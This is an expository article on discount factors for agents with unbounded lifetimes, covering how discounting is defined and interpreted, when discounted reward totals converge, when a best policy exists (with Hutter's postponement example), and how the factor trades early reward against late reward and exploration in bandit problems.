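# Discount factors for agents with unbounded lifetimes: short-sightedness, convergence and the weight of the early steps

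## What does an agent that never stops add up?

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. Economists use discount factors to model how people trade consumption now against consumption later. Computer scientists use them in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from numerical rewards. In both fields, the factor turns a stream of rewards into one number that can be used to rank courses of action. Discounting is most needed when the stream never ends, because the undiscounted total is then usually infinite.

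The usual setting has two parts, an agent and an environment. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which proposes a formal definition of machine intelligence, illustrates them with a "Two Coins Game". In each round, a player guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The game then repeats with two new coins. The player is the agent, and the guess is its action. The environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out, and the observation is how the coins land. A cycle is one exchange in which the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

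Formally, an environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. If the coins are fair, a guess of 1 wins with probability 1/2, and guesses of 0 and 2 each win with probability 1/4. These probabilities don't depend on the history, but in another environment they could, for example if biased coins replaced the fair ones after the player's tenth win.

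A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and the best one for fair coins. A policy can also use the history. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.8, two heads come up 64% of the time and exactly one head 32% of the time, so a policy that counts heads and switches to guessing 2 will overtake one that always guesses 1. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so it covers a program, a person pressing buttons, and even a function that no computer could calculate.

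### Why the plain total fails

If one policy earns 0.1 in every cycle and another earns 1, their totals after $m$ cycles are $0.1m$ and $m$, so the second is ten times better. If the agent never stops, both totals are infinite, and Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that two infinite values cannot be compared. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, always guessing 1 wins an average of half a dollar per cycle and always guessing 0 wins a quarter of a dollar, but over an endless game the plain sum does not distinguish them. It also does not distinguish a policy that wastes its first million cycles from one that never makes a mistake.

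Fixing a lifetime of $m$ cycles would make the comparison possible again, but we would have to know $m$. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, observes that people often don't know it, because how long they are willing to let a system run may depend on how well it is doing. A plain total over $m$ cycles also doesn't depend on whether the rewards come early or late.

### Shrinking the later rewards

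Geometric discounting keeps the infinite sum but multiplies the reward of cycle $k$ by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In Legg and Hutter's example with $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts for $0.7 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 0.42$ if it lies 10 cycles ahead and about 0.004 if it lies 100 cycles ahead.

The weights themselves have a finite sum. Write $S_m = \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^m$ for the first $m$ of them. Multiplying by $\gamma$ shifts every term one place along, so subtracting cancels everything except the two ends:

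$$S_m - \gamma S_m = \gamma - \gamma^{m+1}, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad S_m = \frac{\gamma(1-\gamma^m)}{1-\gamma}.$$

As $m$ grows, $\gamma^m$ shrinks to zero and the sum approaches $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.95$ that is 19. The policy that earns 0.1 forever scores 1.9 and the one that earns 1 forever scores 19, so their scores again differ by a factor of ten.

The 19 is a fact about $\gamma$ and tells nothing about the agent. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the better policy would score 99 for exactly the same behaviour. Legg and Hutter therefore divide by the total weight, and the result is the policy's value:

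$$V = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_k\right], \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward of cycle $k$, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the expectation, the average over all the histories that the policy and the environment could produce together, weighted by their probabilities. This value is a weighted average of rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does. For any $\gamma$, the two constant policies get 0.1 and 1, and always guessing 1 with fair coins gets 0.5. The division doesn't affect the choice of policy, because multiplying all weights by the same positive constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as Lattimore and Hutter (2013) note in *General Time Consistent Discounting*.

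Nothing forces the weights to be powers of one number. Hutter allows any sequence of positive weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \gamma_3, \dots$ (the small number is now a label, not a power), provided that the weights never increase and that their sum is finite. The sum of all weights from cycle $k$ onward is the tail weight,

$$\Gamma_k = \gamma_k + \gamma_{k+1} + \gamma_{k+2} + \dots,$$

and the value of what lies ahead at cycle $k$ is the expected weighted sum of the rewards from $k$ onward, divided by $\Gamma_k$. Geometric weights give $\Gamma_k = \gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. With weights $1/(k(k+1))$, each weight equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, the sum collapses, and $\Gamma_k = 1/k$. Hutter also treats a borderline case in which the weight is 1 up to cycle $m$ and 0 afterwards. Dividing by the total weight $m$ then gives the ordinary average of the first $m$ rewards.

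With geometric discounting, the coming reward carries the same share of the remaining weight, $1-\gamma$, in cycle 1,000 as in cycle 1. At cycle $k$, all the remaining weights contain the factor $\gamma^k$, and so does their sum $\Gamma_k$, so the factor cancels when each weight is divided by the sum.

### Three traps in the notation

Authors differ on where the exponent starts. Legg and Hutter start it at 1, so even the first reward is multiplied by $\gamma$, and the weights add up to 19 when $\gamma = 0.95$. Dewanto and Gallagher start it at 0, so the first reward counts in full and the weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 for the same $\gamma$. For the same rewards, the two totals differ by a factor of $\gamma$, so the choice of convention doesn't change any ranking.

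Dewanto and Gallagher leave the discounted sum as it is, while Hutter's version of the geometric formula starts the exponent at 0 and multiplies the sum by $1-\gamma$, which is the same as dividing it by the total weight. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a score of 12 without this scaling describes the same performance as a score of 0.6 with it.

The third and probably worst trap is confusing the discount factor with the discount rate. Legg and Hutter call $\gamma$ the "discount rate", but economists use that term for a different number, $\rho$, which gives a delay of $k$ periods the weight $\left(\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)^k$. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use this form in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of research on choices over time. A factor of 0.95 corresponds to a rate of about 5.3%. A higher rate means a lower factor and less patience, so "discount factor" is the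 safer name for $\gamma$.

### What the factor can stand for

In the simplest reading, $\gamma$ measures how much less the agent, or whoever built it, cares about later reward than early reward. A second reading comes from finance. If money grows by a fraction $i$ each period, one dollar due next period is worth $1/(1+i)$ dollars today. Setting $\gamma = 1/(1+i)$ and solving for $i$ gives the interest rate that Dewanto and Gallagher quote, $i = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$.

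The third reading does without any preference for the present. Suppose that in every cycle the agent dies with probability $1-\gamma$ before it can collect its reward, whatever it does, and let $N$ be the number of rewards it lives to collect. Reaching the $k$-th reward means surviving $k$ times in a row, so

$$P(N \ge k) = \gamma^k,$$

$$\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k\right] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} P(N \ge k)\,\mathbf{E}[r_k] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbf{E}[r_k].$$

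A mortal agent that adds up its rewards therefore ranks policies exactly as an immortal agent with discount factor $\gamma$ does. Adding $P(N \ge k)$ over all $k$ gives the expected number of rewards, so the total weight $\Gamma$ is the mortal agent's life expectancy in cycles. The agent's value is then its expected total reward divided by its life expectancy.

The argument also works for other weights. In *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023) study learners whose sessions end at a random time, such as a website whose visitors stay for an unpredictable time. They show that maximising expected total reward in such sessions is equivalent to maximising a discounted sum over an endless one, where the weight of step $h$ is the probability that a random-length session is still running at that step. They also show that weights that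 never increase correspond to some distribution of session lengths. Hutter's weight sequences are therefore all survival curves, up to scaling, and the geometric one describes an agent with the same risk of stopping at every step.

Treating $\gamma$ as a survival probability also lets us check whether a given value is plausible. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) models a decision maker whose payoffs are biological fitness, and matches a factor of 0.95 to a mean lifetime of 19 periods. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial plant that makes one decision an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. That is 175,200 steps, and solving $\gamma^{175{,}200} = 0.7$ gives $\gamma \approx 0.999998$. With a factor of 0.95, the same plant would last less than a day on average. For durable machines, a factor like 0.95 can therefore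 hardly be a forecast of breakdown, and must instead reflect a preference for earlier rewards or be chosen for convenience.

Reading $\gamma$ as a survival probability assumes that the agent's chance of continuing is the same whatever it does. Real agents can shorten their own lives, and Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant $\gamma$ may misrepresent an ending that depends on the agent's situation or actions. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the usual geometric probability $\gamma^t$ of reaching step $t$, counting from 0, and adds a separate probability of continuing that varies with the agent's state and action. A policy that takes risks therefore loses some of its later reward.

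### Where the formula came from

Economists described reasons for discounting the future long before they had an equation for it. Frederick and colleagues begin their history with the Scottish economist John Rae, who in 1834 tried to explain why some nations save more than others. Rae noticed that people in dangerous trades and unhealthy climates spend freely ("Sailors and soldiers are prodigals"), which is the survival reading without the mathematics. He also wrote about self-restraint, the wish to leave something to one's heirs, and the appeal of immediate pleasure. Later writers added other factors, and in 1937 the American economist Paul Samuelson replaced them all with a single number, the discount rate, in a five-page article called "A Note on Measurement of Utility".

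His purpose was not really to explain saving. According to Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Samuelson wanted a way to measure the satisfaction a person gets from income, and he proposed to infer it from how that person spreads spending over time. For that he needed some rule for comparing satisfactions at different dates. He chose

$$J = \int_0^b U(x)\,e^{-\pi t}\,dt,$$

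where $U(x)$ is the satisfaction from spending at the rate $x$, $\pi$ is the discount rate, and $b$ is the end of the period. This is geometric discounting in continuous time, with $e^{-\pi}$ in the place of $\gamma$. The period is finite, so infinite totals were not his problem.

Samuelson took the rate to be constant "for simplicity", and he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that a person maximises an integral of this form. He also disavowed any connection with welfare. Economists nevertheless adopted the model almost at once, both to describe behaviour and as a standard for public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute the model's adoption largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula. They report that researchers have since found that virtually every assumption behind it fails to describe people in at least some situations.

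The extension to endless lifetimes came later. Dewanto and Gallagher credit Richard Bellman with studying the discounted total in 1957, and David Blackwell with turning to it in 1962 as a way around infinite sums. Reinforcement learning adopted the same formula, which has worked well for games and other tasks with a clear objective. But Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, writes that nobody has established that a fixed discount factor is suitable for general-purpose use, such as modeling what people prefer.

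## When is the total finite, and when does a best policy exist?

An agent cannot use totals to choose between policies if those totals are infinite. Even when every total is finite, there may be no best policy. For example, an endless list of policies can have totals of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so that each policy is slightly better than the one before.

### Bounded rewards with summable weights

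Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the weights have a finite sum $\Gamma_1$. After $m$ cycles the weighted total is

$$T_m = \gamma_1 r_1 + \gamma_2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma_m r_m \;\le\; \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 + \dots + \gamma_m \;\le\; \Gamma_1,$$

because no reward exceeds 1. No term is negative, so $T_m$ never falls as $m$ grows. A sequence that never falls and never passes a fixed ceiling must settle on a limit, so the infinite total exists and is at most $\Gamma_1$. This is true of every possible stream of rewards, so it is also true of the expected total. If rewards range from −1 to 1, we can add up the gains and the losses separately. Both sums converge, and so does their difference.

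By the same argument, the rewards from cycle $k$ onward add at most $\Gamma_k$ to the total. This tail weight is $\Gamma_1$ minus the sum of the first $k-1$ weights, so it shrinks to zero as $k$ grows.

### Weights that shrink too slowly

It is tempting to think that any weights that fade to zero will do. The weights $1/k$ show otherwise. Group them like this:

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \left(\tfrac13 + \tfrac14\right) + \left(\tfrac15 + \tfrac16 + \tfrac17 + \tfrac18\right) + \dots$$

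Each bracket has twice as many terms as the one before and adds up to more than 1/2. There are infinitely many brackets, so the sum eventually passes any number. It grows too slowly for anyone to discover this by adding up the weights on a computer. The first million weights add up to about 14.4, and it takes roughly $1.5 \times 10^{43}$ of them to pass 100.

The weights $1/k^2$ have a finite sum. From $k = 2$ onward, each is smaller than $1/(k(k-1))$. These bounds are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, the same as Hutter's weights $1/(k(k+1))$, which add up to 1. The first weight is also 1, so the sum is below 2 (the exact value is $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.645$).

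Economists and psychologists often describe human impatience with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $j$ cycles ahead the weight $1/(1+\kappa j)$, where a smaller $\kappa$ means more patience. These weights have an infinite sum. With $\kappa = 1$ they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which is the harmonic series. The sum also diverges for other values of $\kappa$, because $1 +\kappa j \le (1+\kappa)j$ for $j \ge 1$, so each weight is at least $\frac{1}{(1+\kappa)j}$. Earning 0.1 forever and earning 1 forever therefore both still have infinite totals.

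Lattimore and Hutter identify hyperbolic discounting as the only commonly used scheme whose weights don't have a finite sum, and they suggest replacing the weight with $1/(1+\kappa j)^\beta$, where $\beta$ is slightly above 1. For $\kappa = 1$ and $\beta = 1.1$, the sum is about 10.6. Hutter also lists the weights $1/(k \ln^2 k)$, whose sum is finite but even closer to diverging. Their tail weight shrinks only about as fast as $1/\ln k$ and takes about 485 million cycles to fall to 0.05. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the tail weight is $1/k$, which falls to 0.05 in 20 cycles.

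### Rewards that grow

The proof above relied on a ceiling for the rewards. Profits and rents can grow without one. Suppose that the reward is 1 in the first cycle and grows by a factor $g$ in each later cycle, so that $r_k = g^{k-1}$. With geometric discounting the total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k g^{k-1} = \gamma\left(1 + \gamma g + (\gamma g)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma g},$$

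provided that $\gamma g$ is below 1. If $\gamma g$ is 1 or more, the terms never shrink and the total is infinite. With 3% growth, $\gamma = 0.97$ gives $\gamma g = 0.9991$ and the sum converges, while $\gamma = 0.98$ gives 1.0094 and it does not. The boundary is at $1/1.03 \approx 0.9709$.

In finance, the same condition determines whether an endless lease has a finite price. QuantEcon's *Geometric Series for Elementary Economics* values a lease whose payments start at $x_0$ and grow by a factor $G$ per period, while savings grow by a factor $R$. The lease is worth $x_0/(1 - G/R)$ if $G$ is below $R$, but its value is infinite if payments grow at least as fast as savings. At 5% interest and 3% growth, the lease is worth 52.5 times the first payment.

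Close to the boundary, the total is finite but sensitive to $\gamma$. If the reward grows by 3% per step, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.97 to 0.96 cuts the total from about 1,078 to about 86. If the reward stayed at 1, the same change would cut it from 32.3 to 24. A modeler who picks $\gamma$ for convenience can therefore largely determine the result without noticing.

Under geometric discounting, the total stays finite when rewards grow by a fixed amount per step, because their percentage growth falls toward zero. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on have the total $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 380 for $\gamma = 0.95$. With weights such as $1/k^2$, any steady percentage growth in rewards makes the total infinite. At 3% growth per step, for example, $1.03^k$ eventually exceeds $k^2$ and the weighted rewards grow without bound.

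Growth in real economies is uneven, so one might want to know whether $\gamma g$ has to stay below 1 in every period or only on average. Toda (2023), in *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions*, shows that a kind of average is enough. Earlier results put a limit on the fastest possible growth, which rules out many models that switch between expansions and recessions. Toda instead builds a matrix with one entry for each pair of states: the probability of moving from one state to the other, multiplied by the discount factor and by the largest growth that can accompany the move. A unique solution exists if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1. (In simple cases, that eigenvalue is the factor by which the expected discounted reward changes per step in the long run.)

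Suppose an economy grows by 5% in an expansion and shrinks by 1% in a recession, with $\gamma = 0.97$. In an expansion, discounted rewards grow by a factor of $0.97 \times 1.05 = 1.0185$, so the older condition fails. If a coin toss decides the state of each period, average growth is 2%, the eigenvalue is $0.97 \times 1.02 = 0.9894$, and the total is finite. If each period instead repeats the previous state with probability 0.99, the economy still spends half its time in each state, but the eigenvalue rises to about 1.010 and the total is infinite, because the rare very long expansions contribute too much. For a standard problem of how much to save, Toda finds that the eigenvalue condition is sufficient and "almost necessary".

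### A value that no policy reaches

In an example from Hutter, rewards again lie between 0 and 1 and every total is finite, but no best policy exists. The agent can wait or act, and it gets nothing while it waits. If it first acts at cycle $k$, it receives $(k-1)/k$ in that cycle and nothing afterwards. Acting at cycle 1 earns 0, acting at cycle 2 earns 1/2, and acting at cycle 100 earns 0.99.

Without discounting, one more cycle of waiting always improves the payment, by

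$$\frac{k}{k+1} - \frac{k-1}{k} = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}.$$

Every policy that acts is worse than the one that acts a cycle later. The totals come as close to 1 as we like, but no policy earns 1, and an agent that always chooses the better option waits forever and earns nothing. Hutter reaches the same result using finite lifetimes. An agent that lives for $m$ cycles does best to act in its last one, so in the limit as $m$ goes to infinity, it never acts.

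Geometric discounting makes waiting costly. Acting at cycle $k$ now scores $\gamma^k (k-1)/k$, and one more cycle of waiting multiplies the score by

$$\gamma \cdot \frac{k}{k+1} \cdot \frac{k}{k-1} = \frac{\gamma k^2}{k^2-1}.$$

This exceeds 1 exactly when $k^2(1-\gamma) < 1$, that is, when $k < 1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. For $\gamma = 0.95$ the threshold is about 4.47, so waiting is better than acting at cycle 4 but worse at cycle 5, and the best policy acts at cycle 5. For $\gamma = 0.99$ the threshold is exactly 10, so acting at cycle 10 and acting at cycle 11 are equally good.

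| First action at cycle | No discounting | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.451 | 0.490 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.611 | 0.720 |
| 5 | 0.800 | **0.619** | 0.761 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.613 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.539 | **0.814** |
| 11 | 0.909 | 0.517 | **0.814** |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.006 | 0.362 |
| never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are not divided by the total weight. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the best cycle gets later without limit. For $\gamma = 0.9999$, cycles 100 and 101 tie for best. So a factor very close to 1 still gives the agent a best policy, but that policy may take a long time to earn anything.

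Hutter had described a similar failure earlier, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The agent can take $l$ days of holiday after every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, and only holidays earn reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, it should work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. With an unbounded lifetime, it keeps working towards an ever longer holiday and earns 0, "obviously the worst possible behaviour". Hutter retold the example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* under the title "Immortal agents are lazy", and wondered whether a huge but simple lifetime, such as $2^{2^{16}}$ cycles, would make the problem unimportant. A finite lifetime guarantees a best policy if the agent has finitely many options, but in the postponement example that policy waits until the last cycle.

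### Why a best policy usually exists

Lattimore and Hutter prove a theorem (Theorem 10 of their paper) that rules out such failures under two assumptions. One is that there are finitely many actions and observations, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the history and the latest action together fix the reward. The other concerns the far future. Let $\sigma_t$ be the most that any policy can expect to collect from cycle $t$ onward:

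$$\sigma_t = \sup_{\pi}\; \mathbf{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma_i r_i\right].$$

Here $\mathbf{E}_\pi$ is the expectation under policy $\pi$, and the supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no policy's expectation exceeds. The assumption is that $\sigma_t$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. This always holds when the weights are summable, because $\sigma_t$ is at most the tail weight $\Gamma_t$.

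The proof has two halves. Finiteness supplies a candidate for the best policy, and the vanishing tail shows that the candidate really is best.

To find the candidate, we start with an infinite list of policies whose values climb towards the supremum $V^*$. Within any fixed number of cycles there are only finitely many ways to behave. With two actions and two observations, for example, an agent can face $1 + 4 + 16 = 21$ histories when choosing its first three actions, which allows $2^{21} = 2{,}097{,}152$ ways to behave. Because this number is always finite, infinitely many policies on the list must agree about what to do in cycle 1. We keep only those. Of these, infinitely many must agree about what to do at every history that can arise by cycle 2, and we again keep only those. Continuing this way fixes an action for every history, which defines a policy $\pi^*$. For any $t$, the original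 list contains policies that behave exactly like $\pi^*$ before cycle $t$ and have values as close to $V^*$ as we like.

We still have to show that $\pi^*$ has the value $V^*$. Two policies that behave identically before cycle $t$ have the same expected rewards up to then, so their values differ by at most $\sigma_t$. For every $t$, some policies that behave like $\pi^*$ before cycle $t$ have values as close to $V^*$ as we like, so the value of $\pi^*$ is within $\sigma_t$ of $V^*$. Since $\sigma_t$ shrinks to zero, the value of $\pi^*$ equals $V^*$.

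Lattimore and Hutter use topology to prove that a best policy exists. They call two policies close if they first differ at a late cycle. They show that the set of policies is compact (roughly, every infinite list of policies contains an infinite sublist that converges to some policy) and that value is continuous (close policies have close values). The extreme value theorem, which is used in calculus to show that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum, then implies that some policy has the highest value.

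In the undiscounted postponement example, the list is "act at cycle 2", "act at cycle 3", and so on. All but finitely many of these policies wait in any given cycle, so the candidate $\pi^*$ waits forever. The values of the listed policies approach 1, but the value of $\pi^*$ is 0. This gap is possible because $\sigma_t$ does not shrink as $t$ grows, since an agent that has waited until cycle $t$ can still earn almost 1.

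The supremum over all policies is essential here, and Lattimore and Hutter at first left it out. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) assumed only that the expected remaining reward shrinks to zero for each policy separately. The undiscounted postponement example satisfies that assumption, because a policy that acts has nothing left to collect afterwards, and a policy that never acts has nothing to collect at any time. Yet no policy is best, so the 2011 theorem is false as stated. Its proof fails at the continuity step. The policies that agree with $\pi^*$ up to cycle $t$ keep changing as $t$ grows. Each one's remaining reward eventually vanishes, but it may do so later and later along the sequence, so the reward remaining after cycle $t$ need not shrink to zero.

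The assumption of finitely many actions matters too, even for an agent with summable weights. Suppose the agent can name any positive whole number $n$ in its first cycle and immediately receives $(n-1)/n$, with no rewards afterwards. As in the postponement example, there is no best policy, because a larger number always earns more. Discounting doesn't help because the whole reward arrives in the first cycle. Lattimore and Hutter note that without finiteness one would have to settle for policies within some small margin of the best possible value.

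Some definitions also rely on the existence theorem. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed as a model of ideal intelligence, is defined as a policy with the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over a very broad class of environments. If no policy attained the highest value, no agent would meet this definition. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use summable weights, rewards between 0 and 1, and finite sets of actions and observations, and cite Theorem 10 to conclude that AIXI exists. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses compactness in the same way for agents that may choose at random and that judge each policy by its worst case over a set of possible environments.

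### When the weights are not summable

Theorem 10 still covers weights with an infinite sum, including no discounting at all, but only in environments where the total reward the agent can still expect to collect shrinks to zero over time, uniformly over all policies. A cap on the total reward isn't enough. The postponement example is reward-summable, because its rewards never total more than 1, but it has no best policy without discounting.

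With the weights $1/k$, the same environment does meet the condition. Acting at cycle $k$ scores $(k-1)/k^2$, which is less than $1/k$, so the remaining reward tends to zero even though the weights have no finite sum. The best policy acts at cycle 2 and scores 1/4, ahead of 2/9 at cycle 3. Whether a best policy exists under non-summable weights therefore depends on the environment, whereas summable weights guarantee one in every environment with bounded rewards and finitely many options.

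The condition guarantees a best policy, but a best policy can exist without it. Suppose the payment is instead exactly 1 whenever the agent first acts, with no discounting. An agent that has waited until cycle $t$ can still collect 1, so $\sigma_t$ is always 1 and the condition fails, yet every policy that is certain to act is a best policy. If the agent acts with probability $p$ in each cycle, its expected total jumps from 0 when $p$ is zero to 1 for every $p$ above zero. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds that such jumps can occur only at the boundary of the set of policies, where some action has probability zero. If rewards are never negative, value is continuous at the best policies. Learning methods that adjust probabilities in small steps can therefore approach the best value if they keep every probability above zero.

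The total can also be finite because the task ends. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) trains language models without discounting, treating each new piece of text as an action and setting all rewards after the end of the text to zero. Some agents seek knowledge rather than reward, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the total information such an agent expects to gain over an endless life may not converge. One remedy is discounting. Another is to start the agent with a finite amount of uncertainty, since it can't expect to learn more than it initially doesn't know. For example, an agent that begins with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about its environment has only 10 bits to learn.

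A cost of waiting can also replace discounting. In *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026) study problems in which an agent pays a running cost until it stops and then pays an exit cost. They prove that a best policy exists without discounting if the rule "stop once the exit cost is no higher than the running cost" guarantees that the agent eventually stops and keeps the expected running costs below a fixed bound.

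Hutter's example fits this result if each cycle of waiting costs 0.01 and the exit cost at cycle $k$ is the shortfall from a full payment, $1/k$. The simple rule then stops at cycle 100 and gains nothing, because it spends 0.99 on waiting to collect 0.99. The result only requires the rule to stop at a bounded cost, so the rule can perform poorly. The best policy waits as long as the gain from one more cycle, $1/(k(k+1))$, exceeds 0.01, so it acts at cycle 10 and nets $0.90 - 0.09 = 0.81$.

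## How does the discount factor weigh early success against late success?

When rewards are bounded and the agent has finitely many options, a best policy exists for every discount factor below 1. The best policy can change with the factor, even in the same environment, because the factor sets how much early reward the agent will give up for later reward.

### The price of waiting

Since a delay of $n$ cycles multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma^n$, a reward of $R$ after $n$ cycles is worth exactly as much as a reward of 1 now when

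$$R\,\gamma^n = 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad R = \gamma^{-n}.$$

The table shows the $R$ that makes up for each delay.

| Delay in cycles | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.001 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 169 | 2.73 | 1.11 |
| 500 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 152 | 1.65 |

The weight of an early success relative to a later one doubles with every 13.5 cycles between them at $\gamma = 0.95$, and with every 693 cycles at $\gamma = 0.999$. The relative weights under these two factors differ by about 5% when the successes are one cycle apart, and by a factor of more than 80 billion when they are 500 cycles apart.

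An agent is myopic if it gives later rewards so little weight that it prefers a small early reward to a much larger late one. At $\gamma = 0.95$, for example, a reward of 1 after 100 cycles is worth 0.0059 now, so the agent prefers an immediate reward of 0.006. If rewards cannot exceed 1, no single later reward is worth as much as a reward of 1 now.

Legg and Hutter's formula breaks down at the extreme of $\gamma = 0$, because every weight is zero and so is the total. But as $\gamma$ falls to zero, the coming reward's share of the total weight, $1-\gamma$, approaches 1. A fully myopic agent therefore picks whatever action has the highest expected reward in the current cycle, regardless of later rewards. In the Two Coins Game, a fully myopic player does as well as any other, because the player sees both coins whatever it guesses and the guess has no effect on later tosses.

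The discount for a given delay also depends on how long a cycle lasts. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an agent that acts once a day halves a reward's weight for about every two weeks of delay, while one that acts once a second halves it about every 13.5 seconds. To keep the daily agent's preferences while letting it act every hour, we would have to raise $\gamma$ to $0.95^{1/24} \approx 0.9979$.

### A fast start against a better finish

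Legg and Hutter compare two agents, here called the settler and the explorer. The settler quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. The explorer spends its first 80 cycles trying out actions, earning 0.2 per cycle on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the settler has a total reward of 90 and the explorer has 36.

The explorer falls behind by 0.7 per cycle for 80 cycles, or 56 in total, and then regains 0.1 per cycle. It catches up 560 cycles later, at cycle 640, when both agents have a total of 576. After 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 936 to 900, and its lead keeps growing.

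With discounting, the settler's value is 0.9 for every $\gamma$. The explorer's first 80 cycles carry the share $1-\gamma^{80}$ of the total weight and the remaining cycles carry $\gamma^{80}$, so its value is

$$V = 0.2\,(1-\gamma^{80}) + 1.0\,\gamma^{80} = 0.2 + 0.8\,\gamma^{80}.$$

The explorer's score exceeds 0.9 when $\gamma^{80} > 7/8$, which requires $\gamma$ to be above about 0.9983. The explorer scores only 0.21 at $\gamma = 0.95$ and 0.56 at 0.99, but wins with 0.94 at 0.999. To win at $\gamma = 0.95$, it would need a reward of about 43 per cycle after cycle 80, instead of 1.

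If we treat $\gamma$ as a survival probability, the threshold of 0.9983 corresponds to a life expectancy of about 599 cycles. This is slightly less than the 640 cycles that an agent with a fixed lifetime would need, because an agent that dies early incurs only part of the loss from exploring.

An agent that earns 0.2 per cycle for $L$ cycles and 1.0 per cycle thereafter has a higher discounted value than one that always earns 0.9 if $\gamma^L > 7/8$. The largest $L$ that meets this condition is 2 at $\gamma = 0.95$, 13 at 0.99 and 133 at 0.999. Legg and Hutter don't call either agent better. They write that in some situations we want good performance quickly, and in others we care only about the level that the agent eventually reaches.

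### Disasters that lie far ahead

An event 500 cycles away has a weight of $0.95^{500} \approx 7.3 \times 10^{-12}$ at $\gamma = 0.95$, or about 7 in a trillion. At $\gamma = 0.999$ its weight is about 0.61. These weights are also the shares of the total weight that lie beyond the next 500 cycles. So if an agent that would otherwise earn 1 per cycle forever instead earns nothing after the first 500 cycles, its value falls by about 7 trillionths at $\gamma = 0.95$ and by about 61% at $\gamma = 0.999$.

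At $\gamma = 0.95$, an extra reward of $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$ today makes up for this permanent loss. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the loss outweighs 606 full rewards today, so no single reward could make up for it.

The agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ may predict the disaster perfectly and still do nothing about it. When the disaster is 10 cycles away, its weight has risen to 0.60 and the agent will try hard to avoid it, but by then it may be too late to prevent.

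### Why exploration stops

Information is a kind of late reward, because an agent gives up some reward now to get it and benefits from it later. The standard setting for studying this trade-off is the bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, and the options are called arms. Unlike the player in the Two Coins Game, the agent learns about an arm only by pulling it.

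Suppose there are two arms, and the agent knows that one of them pays 0.9 every time. The other pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that it is the good kind. A single pull would settle the matter. If the agent never pulls the unknown arm, its value is 0.9. If it pulls once and then stays with whichever arm is better, its value is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times \gamma \times 0.9,$$

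which is about 0.891 at $\gamma = 0.95$. The agent therefore leaves the unknown arm alone. In the next cycle it has learned nothing, its belief is still 25%, and it faces the same choice again. It will never pull the unknown arm, even if that arm pays 1 every time.

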